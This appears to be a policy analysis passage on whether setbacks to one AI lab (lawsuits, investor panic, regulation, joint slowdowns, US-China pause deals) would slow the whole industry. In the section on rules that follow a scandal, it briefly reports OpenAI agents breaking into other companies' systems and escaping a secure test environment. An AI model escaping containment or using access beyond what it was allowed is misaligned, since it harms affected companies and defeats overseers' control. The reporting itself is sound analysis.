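AI labs sell similar products built with similar methods, which puts them in the top row of Krieger's table. If one lab discovered that a training method was failing, the others would have good reason to pay attention. But most legal setbacks don't reveal whether a method works. Google, for example, would have learned nothing about how to train a model from a Musk victory over OpenAI. The leading labs also have working products and large sales, so they are more like firms in phase III, which largely ignored others' earlier failures. Krieger leaves open how much companies can learn from a rival's failure when a product combines many technologies, as a self-driving car does.

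Regulators could stop Cruise and the gene therapy trials because both needed permission to operate. No American agency licenses the training of AI models. After an accident at one lab, a government would have to find or create the legal power before it could halt similar work everywhere, and the other labs could keep training in the meantime.

The newcomers in these cases also had more time and needed less money than an AI start-up would. A biologist can move into a neighbouring subject with an existing laboratory, and a small electronics company in 1956 could build on a Bell patent without owning a telephone network. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, which needs huge, specialised equipment. Frontier AI is closer to particle physics in this respect. Five years is also far longer than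 any AI lab's lead. If a lab closed, the first replacements would have to come from established rivals, and the studies of Bell and the star scientists offer little evidence about how those rivals would behave.

Cruise's suspension is also a limited guide because Waymo, which kept operating, was already at least as good and didn't need to catch up. If California had suspended Waymo in 2023 instead, passengers would have had to rely on Cruise, whose car had just dragged a pedestrian along the street. The freeway ban of November 2026 is a better test of what happens when a regulator restrains the leader, but it is less than a month old and leaves Waymo free to improve its software everywhere else.

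## When does a setback to one company slow all of them?

After one patient died in a gene therapy trial at one university, American regulators tightened the rules for such trials across the country. But when California suspended Cruise, it let Waymo keep operating. A legal setback to one AI lab could slow the others in four ways. A court could set a precedent, frightened investors could stop paying for chips, lawmakers could regulate the whole industry, or the labs could agree to slow down.

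### Rulings that would bind every lab

A trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, so two judges in the same San Francisco court could disagree about training on books. An appeals court's ruling binds every federal trial judge in its region, and a Supreme Court ruling binds all federal trial judges. A ruling in one region can be enough to affect the AI industry, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. All four are also Delaware corporations, which exposes them to suits in the Third Circuit, the court that ruled against ROSS.

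Four open legal questions differ in how many labs they could affect.

| Open question | Labs the answer would affect | What it could slow |
|---|---|---|
| May a lab train on copyrighted works without permission? | All that train in the United States | Research, through the cost of licences |
| Must a developer pay when an undertested chatbot harms a user? | All that sell to the public | Releases |
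| May a charity turn its AI lab into a business? | OpenAI | Fundraising |
| May technology giants own large stakes in the labs they supply? | OpenAI and Anthropic | Fundraising |

The copyright question could affect the most companies. Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in combined cases that were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance. Anthropic's settlement of $3,000 a book gives a rough idea of what losing might cost. If every lab had to pay that for half a million books, each would owe $1.5 billion, or about 8 percent of what Anthropic spends on research computing in a year. If Anthropic took the whole amount out of that budget, and if a lab needs four times the compute to work twice as fast, Anthropic would work 4 percent slower and lose about two weeks over the year.

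Owners could demand far more than $3,000, or refuse to sell. The same bill would also delay a smaller lab more than Anthropic. But American copyright law does not apply abroad. In 2025 Getty Images dropped the main claim in its London lawsuit against the image-model company Stability AI because it could not show that Stability had trained its model in Britain. An American lab facing a strict ruling could try to train in a country with looser rules, if it could find enough data centres there.

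Rulings on liability would affect other companies more slowly. The states suing OpenAI rely largely on their own laws, so a verdict in Iowa would not bind a judge in Ohio. But lawyers in Ohio could learn from the winning case, and a lab would find it hard to sell a more cautious chatbot in only some states. Every lab would have a reason to test for longer before each release, though it could keep using unreleased models for research.

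Musk's question about OpenAI's charitable origins hardly concerns the other companies, because Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start and Google is an ordinary company. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026), Berkeley law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy, prompted by the trial, asks more broadly whether the leading labs can become independent competitors while Microsoft, Amazon and Google finance them and supply their computers. By May 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, had looked into these partnerships but had not filed a complaint.

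A ban on such stakes would take money from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Krishnamurthy points out that Microsoft might then spend more on its own AI. Total spending on AI might barely fall, but more of it would go to companies that have so far got less for their money. Anthropic's share sale also suggests that at least one lab could now replace a large investor's money by selling shares on the stock market.

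### If investors took fright

If OpenAI failed, its suppliers would suffer first. Its largest cloud contracts from autumn 2025 came to about $610 billion. Companies often revise such contracts, so the figures are a better guide to which suppliers depend on OpenAI than to how much each would lose.

| Supplier | Contract ($ billion) | How well it could absorb the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 300 | Profitable software business, but heavy borrowing to build data centres |
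| Microsoft | 250 | Very large profits from other products, and a 27 percent stake in OpenAI |
| Amazon | 38 | Large profits from retail and cloud computing |
| CoreWeave | 22 | Rents out AI chips and does little else, with large debts |

Rivals share some of these suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, and nearly every AI company buys chips from Nvidia. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, sold all its Nvidia shares in October 2025 as it raised money to invest in OpenAI.

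Mind Matters' *If OpenAI fails, would the tech industry suffer?* recounts the economist Gary Smith's argument, made in November 2025, that OpenAI's failure would have little wider effect. Most big technology companies have borrowed little compared with banks in the 2008 financial crisis, so OpenAI could default on what it owes them without bankrupting them. In 2008, commercial banks held assets worth more than ten times their own capital, and investment banks 30 to 40 times. If a bank's assets are ten times its capital, a 10 percent fall in their value wipes out that capital. At 40 times, a 2.5 percent fall is enough.

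Smith is persuasive about Microsoft and Amazon, but less so about CoreWeave, which has borrowed heavily to buy its chips. He also leaves out the danger that matters most for the pace of AI, which is that even financially sound companies could decide to build fewer data centres after an OpenAI collapse. Anthropic would then find less compute to rent even if none of its suppliers had gone bankrupt.

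Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) gives a gloomier forecast. By December of that year, the Bank of England had warned of a "sharp correction" in technology shares, and the International Monetary Fund had compared their prices to those before the crash of 2000. In Chatham House's scenario, American AI companies would lay off skilled staff, raise prices and turn to military contracts. Chinese developers would be better protected because they get some of their money from the state and concentrate on smaller, cheaper models.

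One of the two reasons it gives for expecting a crash, that language models were reaching a plateau, now looks weak, because METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The other reason, an unclear route to profit, still applies to OpenAI but applies less well to Anthropic than it did. If OpenAI failed in late 2026, investors could therefore compare it with at least one large lab that had real customers and was close to breaking even. That would make a general panic less likely, though share prices can fall a long way for poor reasons.

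### What slower compute growth would cost

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a shortage of compute would delay AI. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. At 50 percent reliability, the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute for research and training also grew exponentially.

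In their model, an AI system's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which need compute too. If compute grows more slowly, labs therefore lose twice, first through smaller training runs and then through fewer discoveries. After a short adjustment,

growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute

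where *c* is a constant that they estimate from OpenAI's past. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A single straight line on a logarithmic scale fit the relation between compute and time horizon well across both families, though time horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call this evidence limited.

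They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In that projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that completes them 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

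These forecasts describe a gradual slowdown, not a crash followed by a recovery. But by the same rule, a crash would delay AI development by roughly the length of the slowdown multiplied by the share of compute growth lost.

| Fall in compute growth | Delay if it lasts one year | Delay if it lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 3 months | 6 months |
| A half | 6 months | 12 months |
| All of it | 12 months | 24 months |

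Each leading lab recently moved the public frontier forward by about one to three months, which suggests that losing the leader would delay AI by about that long. By that estimate, a panic that halved the growth of compute for one year would delay AI at least twice as long. If growth never returned to its old rate, the delay would keep increasing.

The table probably overstates the loss. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms, which rules out AI speeding up its own development without more chips. METR's findings at Anthropic count against that assumption, since progress there sped up without faster growth in training compute. An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow progress only "somewhat", because labs would put more effort into algorithms.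 But AI systems that do research also need chips, so a lab short of compute could run fewer of them.

A panic would also take time to affect the labs. Builders would finish many of the data centres they had already paid for, and a lab with cash could rent them cheaply once weaker competitors had dropped out. The shortage would come a year or two later, because nobody had ordered new centres during the panic.

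### Rules that follow a scandal

The events of 2026 are an early test of whether trouble at one lab leads to limits on all of them. OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems in July. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. Other labs had also disclosed incidents.

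The White House answered on 29 September with the Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Gan sets out the four layers of controls that each company promised:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
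- An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, though according to the text it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

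Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, even if the four layers were compulsory, because each lab would still gain as much as before from finishing sooner. Gan also tests a requirement that every lab use 25 percent of its compute for safety research instead of 5 percent. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the labs raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent.

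That last result leaves no compute for customers, which no lab that depends on sales could accept. If the labs kept serving customers as before, the compute for the extra safety work would have to come from capability research, whose share would drop from 50 to 30 percent. Gan's formula for the finish date then gives 21 months instead of 18. A demanding safety rule could therefore slow every lab without mentioning speed, but the accord does not specify how much safety work a company must do.

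Some governments have made safety duties compulsory. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. It can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model.

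California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. In October the New York City Council was considering ten AI bills. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the RAISE Act might make the city's bills unnecessary.

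These laws require tests, plans and reports but don't limit how fast labs train models. After a scandal, they would matter mainly because officials would already have some powers to use. If an accident at one lab exposed a flaw that other labs' models shared, the Commission could require all of those labs to make changes before selling the models in Europe, much as American regulators did with gene therapy trials that used the same kind of virus.

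The federal government has shown little interest in a rule that would limit the speed of AI development. Trump has argued that regulation of AI companies, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A disaster with many victims could change that. The break-ins of 2026 were embarrassing and costly, but they did not harm the public on the scale that usually forces a government to act when it would rather not.

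### When the labs agree to slow down

Labs could also respond to a rival's accident by agreeing to go more slowly. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for such cooperation. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly approved the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement.

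The subscribers want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. They say the labs may not take the "shortcut" of holding back together instead of each taking responsibility for itself.

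To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. Four executives who endorse the same idea in public have not necessarily made one, and companies in the same business often reach the same opinion separately. But the suit could discourage cooperation long before a verdict, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

American judges condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The rule of reason would probably apply to labs that share a test for dangerous abilities, but an agreement to delay their next models by six months would be closer to restricting output.

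AI companies that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to weigh public safety against competition. AI companies could reply that safety standards help the market work because customers want trustworthy products. That argument supports an agreement to use the same safety test better than it supports an agreement to delay.

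Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Both can be right, because labs can improve and publish their own safety measures under existing law but have good reason to ask permission before agreeing with each other on when to stop training.

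Washington reacted coldly. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, though he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, though other senators had tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

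The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether competing labs need special protection to slow down together. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge their plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The Chamber named no respondents and gave no totals, so its summary is a rough guide to legal opinion.

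Guidance would fill a gap because, as Krishnamurthy points out, the agencies withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors and have not replaced them. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than people in the debate suggest. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposes its own structure for safety talks.

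If the subscribers win, every lab will have to take the ruling into account, but it would make a slowdown less likely. Each company could still pause alone, which the labs say would hurt them too much, but would face damages for pausing together. A limit set by Congress would avoid this problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

### Would China carry on?

A setback to one American lab leaves the others ahead of China, but a rule that slowed all of them might end that lead. The Trump administration's main argument against a pause is that China would not join. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters" (Axios).

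How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts. The best Chinese open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, and Chinese labs borrow heavily from American work. In Gan's example of two countries, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops completely, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. By those figures, the United States could stop alone for a few months and still be ahead, but not for two years.

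Bessent's argument also assumes that China would refuse any deal. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, also doubts that China would agree to one, and notes that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a verified slowdown never mentions China. He thinks China is interested in safeguards mainly because they would blunt the American advantage. China could accuse the United States of similar self-interest, since American labs would keep their lead if everyone stopped at once.

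The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. Neither side announced any limit on the pace of development.

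People who favour a slowdown answer that both sides could accept limits and check each other's compliance. Gan describes one such proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing capacity, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in data centres open to audit.

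Gan asks how long such a pause could last before one side had too much to gain by cheating. Each country watches the other and can restart its own work if it finds a secret project, so the agreement holds as long as each has time to react. That time shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and a country that cheats with more chips advances faster. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months of cheating to catch up when the pause begins, but less than six months two years later. Deterring cheating takes more and more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

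| Terms of the agreement | How long it can hold in Gan's example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

None of these comes close to Plan A's five years. The figures rest on assumed costs and national payoffs, so a diplomat could not use them to decide how many months to ask for. They do suggest that even rivals that distrust each other could pause together for a time, and that cheaper inspection would let them pause a good deal longer.

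New chips shorten the pause in Gan's model, so an agreement that also limited their installation should last longer. Inspectors could start with the supply chain, because so much of it runs through ASML and TSMC. But China is building its own chip industry to stop depending on them, and inspectors would also have to check every factory it opens outside the existing supply chain.
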